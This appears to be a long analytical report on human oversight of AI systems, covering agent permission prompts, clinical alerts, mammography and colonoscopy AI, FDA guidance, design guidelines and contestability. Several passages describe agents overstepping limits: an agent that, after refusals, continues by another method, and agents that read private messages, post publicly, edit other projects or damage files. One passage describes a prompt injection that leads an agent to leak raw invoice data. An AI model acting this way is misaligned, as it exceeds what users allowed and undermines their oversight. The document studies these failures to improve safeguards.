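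On August 14, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, except where users had already chosen another setting. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The company benefits from this because an agent that stops less often can do more of the work that customers pay for. The testers also had less reason to be careful than real users, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or the software would stop a safe one.

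Without automated review, though, many users would have checked the agent's actions carelessly or not at all. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with the prompts switched off. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of those asked said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. People probably overstate how careful they are in such surveys.

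Refusing an agent's request can also be ambiguous. After one of the practitioners refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different method. The practitioner had meant to rule out the whole approach, or at least could not tell whether the new method complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest giving users separate ways to refuse a single action and to forbid an entire approach.

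### Prompts that show consequences

Even a careful reader can approve a harmful action if the approval prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and the user could detect the problem only from the file's history.

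The researchers designed a screen that quotes the user's original restriction and lists the exact file and recipient. It also states the consequence in one sentence, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and links to the events that support this statement. The screen does not label the action a violation, so the user can make that judgment.

They compared it with three other screens. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen, each decided on 12 requests. Half of the 960 requests were unsafe.

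| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing the same facts around the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points after statistical adjustment. But the plausible range was from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise, so the experiment doesn't show that the arrangement itself helped. It made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of steps, where people approved seven of the 30 requests with each of the last two screens.

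Unsafe approvals are a form of overreliance and refusals of legitimate requests are a form of underreliance, so the same trade-off applies here as with cognitive forcing. Compared with the short description, the consequence screen prevented 37 unsafe approvals in 120 and caused seven extra refusals in 120. It produces more right decisions only if more than 16% of requests are unsafe (7 / (37 + 7)). If only 1% are unsafe, the screen is worthwhile when an unsafe approval is at least 19 times as bad as a needless refusal. That may well be true of leaked customer records, but not of most routine file edits. The screen also takes 17 seconds longer per prompt, which would add about 14 minutes to a session with 50 prompts.

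The statements on the screen were always correct in this experiment. In a separate test, the software that generates them missed seven of 120 violations and marked another six as having too little evidence to judge. A user who has learned to rely on the summary may be less likely to notice what it omits.

### Rules written in advance

Users could avoid many prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do, but existing tools for this are uneven. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents and finds sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

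*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested permission rules written by users on 113 people without a software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was traveling. One group had to approve each action. For another group, a language model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. The last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

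| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. The difference was statistically significant compared with approving every action, but not compared with automated review after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules themselves let little through, since people set 114 of the 140 to "ask". Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 when asked.

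Yan's experiment can't show why these users approved so much. Setting a rule may have made them feel they had already taken precautions. A person might also welcome some of the extra actions, such as buying a $12 travel insurance policy, and no real money or data was at stake. But participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had earlier said an assistant should never take. All three groups reported a high sense of control, including the one that stopped the least.

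The result qualifies the previous section's case for written rules. An agent may obey "ask before paying a new supplier" nearly every time, but the rule protects the owner only if the owner reads the question. Yan suggests software could turn repeated approvals into narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so the software should at least ask the user to confirm the rule.

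### Previews and undo

Zhong and colleagues analyzed 290 public reports about coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or that had flaws that could let this happen. In 80, the user had turned approvals off. In 31, a prompt asked for approval but gave the user too little information to judge the action. Prompts usually show a command but not its effects, so a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script may also approve anything hidden in the script. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss or other irreversible harm. People tend to publicize disasters, so these figures don't measure how often agents cause them.

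The researchers built a file system to make approval less necessary. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them. After each command, it shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier version if something went wrong. At the end, the user sees one list of everything the agent added, altered, renamed or deleted.

In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agents treated the changes as part of the task, but the user could still reject them from the list of changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as they did with an ordinary file system and needed less user input.

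A list of actual effects is easier to judge than a command that might have many effects, but the user still has to notice one bad deletion among a hundred good edits. Undo can't reverse the leak of a password, so the file system requires the user's approval before the agent reads sensitive files. The file system doesn't cover payments or sent emails. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. A large payment to someone the user has never dealt with would still need approval beforehand.

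### Fewer decisions at a higher level

People approved 97% of prompts but rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they should make fewer decisions, each covering more of the work. A user reviews one plan instead of 50 prompts, and the plan describes the task in terms the user is likely to care about. One Magentic-UI participant said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose" of having it.

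The 39% figure shows that people engage with plans, but not that they judge them well. Someone might reject a sound plan out of personal preference or because they have changed their mind. Anthropic planted dangerous commands rather than flawed plans, so its data can't show whether users would catch more than 13.6% of flawed plans. The experiment with 248 people gives some reason to doubt that they would.

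Reviewing only plans and results also leaves the steps in between to the agent and the software that checks it. In the auditor example, the plan to send summary totals was fine, and the violation came later. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent also changed others without exceeding its permissions. Omissions are even harder to see. When Magentic-UI collected recipes without scrolling down the page, nothing in the list showed what was missing.

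Anthropic still advises people to review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. If software handled the rest, the owner might see one consequence screen a month instead of 50 prompts a day, and the extra 17 seconds would hardly matter. But the owner would then have to judge a rare, serious request after weeks of harmless ones. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert.

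## Decision support for clinicians

For years, hospital software has warned clinicians about drug interactions, allergies and duplicate prescriptions. Most of these warnings turn out not to matter, but a few are serious. Clinicians also work under pressures that most experiments leave out, such as waiting patients and the risk that a mistake will lead to an injury or a lawsuit.

### Alerts and overrides

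An interruptive alert, usually a pop-up window, makes the clinician respond before continuing. A passive alert, such as an icon beside a drug's name, takes less time but is easier to overlook. In a systematic review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, only interruptive alerts had support from randomized trials. Every study of passive alerts reported positive results, but none assigned clinicians at random. More forceful alerts can also do harm, and one that came close to blocking the order caused clinically important delays in treatment.

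Clinicians override most drug alerts, going ahead despite the warning. The review cites override rates of 49% to 96%. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives the same range, with a median of 87% for drug interaction alerts. The two reviews cite different studies for the range, so its origin is unclear and the reviews should not count as independent evidence.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision. According to *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, the alert may be a duplicate, or the clinician may already know of a good reason to make an exception. One hospital's system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four that mattered. A doctor who overrode only the other 44 would miss none of them, but would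 have a higher override rate (92%) than a doctor who dismissed 42 at random (87.5%) and probably missed at least three of the four.

But picking out the four takes attention, and many alerts use it up. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported being less vigilant, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than ten. Wards with more alerts may also be busier, so the alerts may not be the only cause. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding false alarms can become a habit that carries over to real ones.

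The hospital with 48 alerts per admission withdrew its system and cut the number of alerts by 75%. If it removed only insignificant alerts, about one in three of the remaining alerts would be significant, up from one in 12.

Fear of blame makes it harder to cut alerts. After a patient is harmed, a hospital may find it harder to defend a missing warning than one that a doctor ignored. Overriding a warning also leaves a record that a lawyer could use, so doctors have a reason to order an extra test even if the patient doesn't need it. Hospital doctors interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* wanted fewer, less disruptive alerts that they could customize, but their priorities differed from those of the people who govern the systems.

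Hospitals have tried interrupting prescribers only for severe risks, asking for a reason when someone overrides a serious alert, and using software that learns which alerts each prescriber ignores. Such software could hide the alerts that a tired prescriber has stopped reading.

### Green, yellow and red in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, used color-coded alerts for an AI assistant called AI Consult. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied its use by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The newer version runs in the background:

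1. The clinician records part of the visit, such as the patient's history, the diagnosis or the medications.
2. When the clinician moves to another field, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o.
3. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action.
4. Green means no concern and appears as a check mark. Yellow means moderate concern and appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge.
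5. The clinician changes the decision or leaves it. A change triggers another check.

In this workflow, the clinician acts first, and the system adds friction only when the AI detects a serious risk. Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first checked the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda later added the green check mark because clinicians without it had waited in case a warning was coming.

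Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in early 2025, and the study covered almost 40,000 visits. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. The error rates below are approximations calculated from the published reductions for the main study period.

| Type of error | Visits without AI Consult | Visits with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
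|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

The main results measure the combined effect of the alert design and a management campaign. In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were smaller and not statistically significant. Clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues whose warnings the software recorded but did not show. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians with the tool, tracked how often each one left warnings unresolved, and told them how they compared with their peers. Their rate fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at 40%.

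Errors were also common when the check mark was green. Raters found diagnostic errors in 21% of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was green, compared with 46% where it was red. For treatment, they found errors in 34% of the green cases. A clinician who stopped looking for errors after seeing green would miss these.

The error ratings are uncertain too. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance. The physicians also saw only the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the patients treated with AI Consult and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not significant. OpenAI funded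 the study and took part in the analysis.

Korom and colleagues also found signs of learning. The share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but there was no similar drop among those without it. AI Consult would be a boost if the improvement lasted without the tool, but nobody tested that. Some of the drop may also have come from clinicians learning what to write to avoid a warning.

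### A trial with patient outcomes

In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 Penda clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis.

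Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group. Neither result was close to conclusive. The plausible effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate.

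The difference between the two studies is less surprising than it looks. Raters in the first study found treatment errors in about half of visits, but in the second study, treatment failed for only about one patient in 50. Many people recover from a minor illness even when the prescription is wrong, so fewer errors may not visibly improve outcomes within two weeks. The second study also began in the same network of clinics four days after the first ended, so some clinicians in its control group may already have used the tool and learned from it.

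An expert panel judged the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans better. But the interface let clinicians copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so a better note doesn't prove that the clinician reasoned better.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in another 57%, and the panel thought their response was justified in 28%. This points to underreliance, even though the advice interrupted clinicians and they had to acknowledge it. Clinicians had no incentives to use the tool, unlike in the first study's main period. Agweyu and colleagues regard this as closer to routine care, and the lack of incentives may explain part of the weaker result.

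### Where the AI enters an image reading

Radiologists face a different arrangement, because the AI can examine the same image they do. In traditional breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram. An AI can enter this process at several points:

| Use of the AI | What the radiologist still does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marks findings during the reading | Examines the image and judges each mark | Unmarked areas get less attention |
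| Shows findings after the reading | Forms a view alone, then considers disagreements | Reading takes longer, or the first view sticks |
| Replaces the second reader | Reads every image once and helps settle disagreements with the AI | The AI and the remaining reader miss the same cancers |
| Sorts images by risk | Spends more effort on images the AI rates as risky | A cancer with a low score gets less scrutiny |

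The experiments on order of judgment described earlier are relevant to choosing between the first two. When AI replaces one of two readers, the benefit of a second reading depends on whether the two judgments are independent. If two readers each miss 20% of cancers, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 4%. If a radiologist sees the AI's marks from the start and follows them, the combined miss rate returns to 20%, although there are still nominally two opinions.

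According to Lund University, the AI in the Swedish MASAI trial gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and it marked suspicious findings for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's latest results. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) reports that an earlier analysis found a 44% reduction in readings, which implies that a single radiologist read about 88% of the mammograms.

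The latest results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one is due, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading, among 105,934 randomly assigned women. News reports described this as a 12% reduction, but the difference is between about 82 women with AI and 93 without, and chance could easily produce it. The trial established noninferiority, which means the AI workflow was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

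The AI workflow found a significantly larger share of cancers at screening. epocrates gives 73.8% for standard reading, and the other published figures imply about 80% with AI. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

An earlier analysis found that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers, or cancers in roughly 75 more women by the same calculation. Only about 11 fewer women had interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would have been found at a later screening without AI or, in some cases, perhaps never. More encouragingly, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that women in the AI group were less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced cancer in the following two years.

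MASAI is strong evidence that this division of labor can save radiologists' time without making screening worse. The trial did not separate the effect of the sorting from the effect of the marks, or test how well the radiologists read without AI afterward.

### An AI that argues both sides

A mark on an image points toward one conclusion, but in the "judicial" design the AI presents a case for each of two rival diagnoses and the clinician judges between them. *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) had already examined replacing advice with one explanation for each possible outcome.

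Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, tested the judicial design with 16 spine surgeons and radiologists, who examined 18 difficult X-rays for vertebral fractures. Each clinician first recorded a diagnosis alone. The AI then showed maps highlighting the parts of the image that supported each opposing diagnosis, and the clinician decided again.

The clinicians' confidence rose, particularly on complex cases, though this is a benefit only if their accuracy kept up. Less experienced users benefited less, and the researchers suggest that weighing two arguments may have demanded too much of them. If so, the design works worst for the people most likely to need help. The researchers also conclude that the design may reduce overreliance and preserve a sense of agency. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment compared the results with the clinicians' own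 first answers, so it does not show whether the judicial design works better than an ordinary recommendation.

The design resembles the evaluative interface that Le and colleagues tested on house prices. Giving both sides equal space hides the AI's level of confidence, so the judicial format makes most sense when that confidence is low or when the clinician has information the AI lacks, such as how the patient was injured.

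### Colonoscopy after AI

Researchers can study doctors' unaided performance when the doctors work with AI on some days and without it on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did this at four Polish centers in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centers introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, then switched it on or off depending on the date.

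The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop of six percentage points was statistically significant and remained so after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

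One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and searched less carefully without it. But this was an observational study, with no centers that went without AI over the same months, and other things changed at the same time:

- The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, partly because Poland had suspended its screening program and the centers took more patients from waiting lists. Busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking.
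- The patients changed, and for more than a third of them the reason for the examination was unknown. Adjusting for age and sex cannot remove differences that nobody recorded.
- The biggest drops came at the two centers with the highest starting rates. An unusually high rate tends to fall back toward the average whatever happens.

On days when the AI was on, the detection rate was 25.3%, still below the 28.4% from before its introduction. Randomized trials elsewhere have found that AI raises detection, so something such as the workload or the mix of patients may have lowered detection on all days. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that those trials may have exaggerated the AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined, and their data fit both explanations.

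The study by Budzyń and colleagues gives good reason to look for skill loss, but it does not establish that AI caused the drop. They call for randomized crossover trials, in which doctors would alternate between periods with and without AI in random order. They also suggest studying whether cognitive forcing could protect doctors' skills.

### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, the law makes a clinician's ability to check a recommendation part of the test for whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated January 29, sets out four conditions. To escape regulation as a device, software must:

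1. not analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing
2. work with medical information such as patient records or clinical guidelines
3. support or give recommendations to a health professional
4. enable the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for and what information it needs, and explain in plain language how they built and tested it. Clinicians should be able to tell whether the data came from patients like theirs. The output should show how the recommendation applies to the patient and whether any information is missing. The FDA also warns against overloading the reader and advises putting the most relevant information first.

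Software for urgent decisions fails the test because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's cardiovascular risk from information such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but if the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. The guidance's stated reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, and it cites a 2004 conference paper for the claim that urgency makes this bias worse. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

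Software that reads mammograms or colonoscopy video fails the first condition, however well it explains itself. A tool like AI Consult, which works from written notes, would be harder to place. It gives a reason for every warning, but a language model's stated reason may not reflect how it arrived at the color. (Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.)

The fourth condition concerns whether clinicians can review a recommendation, not whether they do. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people could read the AI's explanation and still accepted most of its wrong answers. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests to show that their software qualifies, but its recommendations for the fourth condition do not include testing how many planted errors clinicians catch.

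## Design guidelines and the right to contest AI decisions

The FDA's conditions apply only to medical software. For most other products, designers rely on voluntary guidelines, and technology companies wrote the best-known ones. These guidelines are about the person using the product. But someone affected by an AI-assisted decision, such as a claimant denied benefits, may never see the interface and still needs a way to contest the result.

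### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, condensed two decades of advice in four stages:

1. They collected 168 recommendations from companies, press articles and research papers, grouped them into 35 ideas and kept 20. They dropped ideas that were too vague to design for (such as "build trust"), too specific or not particular to AI.
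2. Eleven team members looked for examples of the 20 in 13 products, then merged, split and dropped guidelines until they had 18.
3. Forty-nine practitioners, mostly designers and researchers, examined 20 popular products, including music recommenders, email filters and voice assistants. They reported 313 cases of a product following a guideline, 277 of a product violating one, 89 in between, and 106 where the guideline didn't apply.
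4. The team reworded nine guidelines that had confused people, and 11 experts preferred the new wording for eight of them.

*A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) found that Microsoft, unlike Google and Apple, had explained how it developed and evaluated its guidelines. Microsoft's evaluation tested whether the guidelines were clear and relevant, but not whether following them improved people's decisions.

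The second stage also removed two guidelines that matter for agency, one to tell users when to take control and one to hand over to a human where appropriate. The team found few examples of either and merged both into a broader guideline about what to do when the system is in doubt. But a practice can be rare because companies neglect it, and these two guidelines may be the most useful ones for an agent that stops halfway through booking a trip.

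### Dismissal, correction, doubt and global controls

Four of the 18 guidelines deal most directly with control. A system should be easy to dismiss or ignore when the user doesn't want its help, and its output should be easy to edit or recover from when it is wrong. When the user's goal is unclear, the system should request clarification or do less. Users should also have global controls over what the system monitors and how it behaves. Practitioners in the 2019 study found these controls relevant to many products but often missing.

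In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) tested how people react to each guideline. Participants in an online survey read descriptions of two imaginary office software products, one that followed the guideline and one that violated it. They rated both products and chose the one they would rather use. Some participants read that the software worked well most of the time, and others read that it worked well only sometimes.

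| Guideline | Product that violated it | Preferred the product that followed it | Effect on feeling in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy dismissal | No button to close suggested slide designs | 92% | 0.23 |
| Easy correction | No changes allowed after choosing a suggested design | 93% | 0.32 |
| Ask or do less when in doubt | Completed a word with its best guess instead of listing options | 94% | 0.20 |
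| Global controls | No setting to mark certain contacts as important | 89% | 0.10 |

The last column gives an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much of the variation in ratings came from following or violating the guideline. Li and colleagues caution against comparing the guidelines with one another, because each survey described a different product or feature.

Some people preferred a product that didn't follow a guideline. When one program defined acronyms according to the user's workplace and another always used a standard dictionary, 39% chose the dictionary. Some wanted to see every definition and choose for themselves. *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021) also reports that people generally found the products that followed the guidelines more useful, but it analyzes the same survey data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

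The surveys can't show whether the guidelines improve judgment, because participants never used the software or had a chance to catch a mistake. They also compared having a control with having none. Most people will prefer software with a close button, for example, but knowing that doesn't help a designer choose between two kinds of button. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reading a sentence about poor performance doesn't reproduce the frustration of experiencing it.

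Two of the 18 surveys failed because the difference between the products was too subtle. One of them concerned the guideline to make clear how often the system makes mistakes, which is probably the most relevant to overreliance. Another survey suggests that following a guideline could even increase overreliance. Participants trusted a spreadsheet program more when they read that it explained its recommendations, even though they read nothing about what the explanations contained.

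One participant's comment suggests that global controls may carry a similar risk. The participant preferred the email program without the setting because it came with no assurance that important contacts would be sorted correctly, so they would watch it more closely. In Yan's experiment with agents, people who had written their own permission rules stopped the fewest overreaching actions but still reported a high sense of control.

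### Google's guidebook

Google PAIR first published its *People + AI Guidebook* in May 2019. The May 2021 edition combines six chapters with design patterns, worksheets, case studies and workshop materials. Google's *People-centered AI*, a later conference session on generative AI, drew on a further update. Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025) reproduces five principles from the guidebook, the first of which is to design for the appropriate level of user autonomy.

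Under that principle, designers should consider the user's task and expertise, and the effort needed to steer the AI. They should also work out what people are willing to delegate and when to leave control entirely with them. Microsoft's guidelines mostly assume that the AI feature exists and describe how it should behave, so Google's principle covers the earlier decision of whether to use AI for the task.

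Google's principle is harder to check, however. An inspector can see whether an email program has a setting for important contacts, but two inspectors could easily disagree about whether its level of autonomy is "appropriate". Amershi and colleagues might well have dropped such a principle in their first stage for being too vague. Google says its recommendations draw on data and insights from over a hundred of its staff, industry experts and academic research, but drawing on these sources is not a test of whether the advice works.

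### Chatbots and agents

Microsoft's web page *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, which has the same title as the paper, still presents all 18 guidelines as best practices. But the products in the 2019 study mostly made predictions and recommendations. Voice assistants, probably the closest of these products to today's chatbots, had the most reports that a guideline didn't apply. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2024) argued that no guidelines from researchers in human-computer interaction had yet addressed the particular problems of generative AI.

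The four guidelines on control are still good advice, but they become harder to follow:

- **Dismissal.** Ignoring a film recommendation has no consequences. Dismissing an agent halfway through a task may leave a flight booked and no hotel.
- **Correction.** A user can fix a wrong word in a chatbot's draft, but a mistake in its reasoning may run through the whole text. With an agent, correction may require undoing actions in other systems, which isn't always possible.
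- **Doubt.** An autocomplete feature can list three or four words. A chatbot would have to recognize that it is unsure before it could ask, and it may state a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.
- **Global controls.** A setting for one email folder has a predictable effect. A rule such as "don't contact customers" leaves an agent to interpret whether an automatic delivery notice counts.

Amershi and colleagues also left out anything a designer couldn't check by looking at the interface. That excluded Horvitz's principle of weighing the benefits and drawbacks of an action before taking it, because the system does this internally. An agent could therefore have well-designed buttons for stopping and editing and still be far too quick to act.

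### Human agency in OpenAI's Model Spec

Companies can also try to train models to respect people's choices. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organized around five values: human agency, faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

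*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an example about an angry email, in which the model may point out that the user could regret sending it and help the user reflect. The model should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made.

An interface rule could instead delay every message by 30 seconds, whatever its content, and anyone could check that the delay worked. A model can respond to what the email says and leave ordinary messages alone, but it may also miss the anger or object to a justified complaint. Its behavior can vary between conversations, so evaluators would have to test many of them to learn how often it follows the value. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the Spec's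 rules are also defaults that users and developers can change.

A model's respect for the user's wishes and a stop button in the interface can complement each other. If the model fails to respect those wishes, the user needs a button that works independently of the model.

### Contestable AI by design

Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that a system can follow their guidelines on social norms and bias and still seriously affect people's lives or livelihoods. Contestability is meant to protect those people. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) found that most frameworks for responsible AI did not explicitly include contestability, and that some treated it as part of transparency or fairness.

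Kars Alfrink and others developed a design framework for contestability in 2022 from a review of the research literature. As summarized in *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), they define contestable AI as "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout its life, with an established procedure connecting the people it affects to the people who control it. The framework has five system features: built-in safeguards, interactive control over decisions, explanations, ways to request human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinize the system. It also has six development practices, because people can contest a system during development as well as after it has made a decision. *Contestable Camera Cars* notes that nobody had validated the framework and that it offered practitioners few examples.

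Suppose a part-time cleaner applies for housing benefit. In March, the cleaner's employer paid €2,400 in overdue wages covering four months. The benefits office's software reads this as monthly income, which is above the limit of €1,500, and recommends refusal. A caseworker confirms it. A working design would then go through five steps:

1. **Notice.** The cleaner gets a letter saying that the office has refused the claim, that software contributed to the decision, and how long there is to challenge it. If the message goes to an online account the cleaner never opens, the deadline may pass first.
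2. **Reasons.** The letter says that the office counted €2,400 as monthly income, names the source of the figure and gives the limit. "Your income is too high" would not reveal the mistake. A technical account of how the software weighs 40 factors wouldn't either.
3. **A channel.** The cleaner can reply online, by phone or on paper, and attach a payslip showing that the payment covered four months. A form that only allows the cleaner to select "I disagree" gives the office nothing new to consider.
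4. **A reviewer with power to change the result.** Someone other than the first caseworker checks the payslip, recalculates the income as €600 a month and grants the benefit. The reviewer needs enough time and access to the original documents, and must be able to overrule the software without a manager's permission.
5. **A record that feeds back.** The office records that the software mistook back pay for regular income. It fixes the error and searches for other claims refused for the same reason.

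The first four steps form a chain:

share of wrong refusals corrected = chance of learning about the refusal × chance of spotting the mistake × chance of filing a challenge × chance that the reviewer corrects it

Suppose that 90% of wrongly refused claimants learn about the refusal in time, half of them can see what is wrong, 40% of those file a challenge, and reviewers correct 60% of the wrong refusals they review. The office would then correct about 11% of its wrong refusals (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6). Even perfect reviewers would raise this only to 18%. The fifth step can help the other 82% because it allows the office to find people who never complained.

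### How often people contest and succeed

American health insurance provides some of the clearest figures on appeals, though they cover all refusals, whether or not AI was involved. KFF, a health policy research organization, reported that in 2023 people appealed 11.7% of the refusals of advance approval in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance program for older people. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of these appealed refusals. In plans sold on HealthCare.gov, people appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims, and insurers reversed 44% of the refusals appealed.

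For every 1,000 Medicare Advantage refusals, people appealed 117 and won about 96. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't. But if the other 883 refusals had been appealed with even a quarter of that success rate, another 180 would have been reversed. An appeal can succeed because a doctor sends in a missing document, so a reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable.

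A low number of challenges is poor evidence that a system makes good decisions. It may mean that people don't know about the decision, can't see what is wrong or don't expect to win. A high reversal rate is also ambiguous, since it could come from careful reviewers, bad first decisions or a process so difficult that only people with the strongest cases try it.

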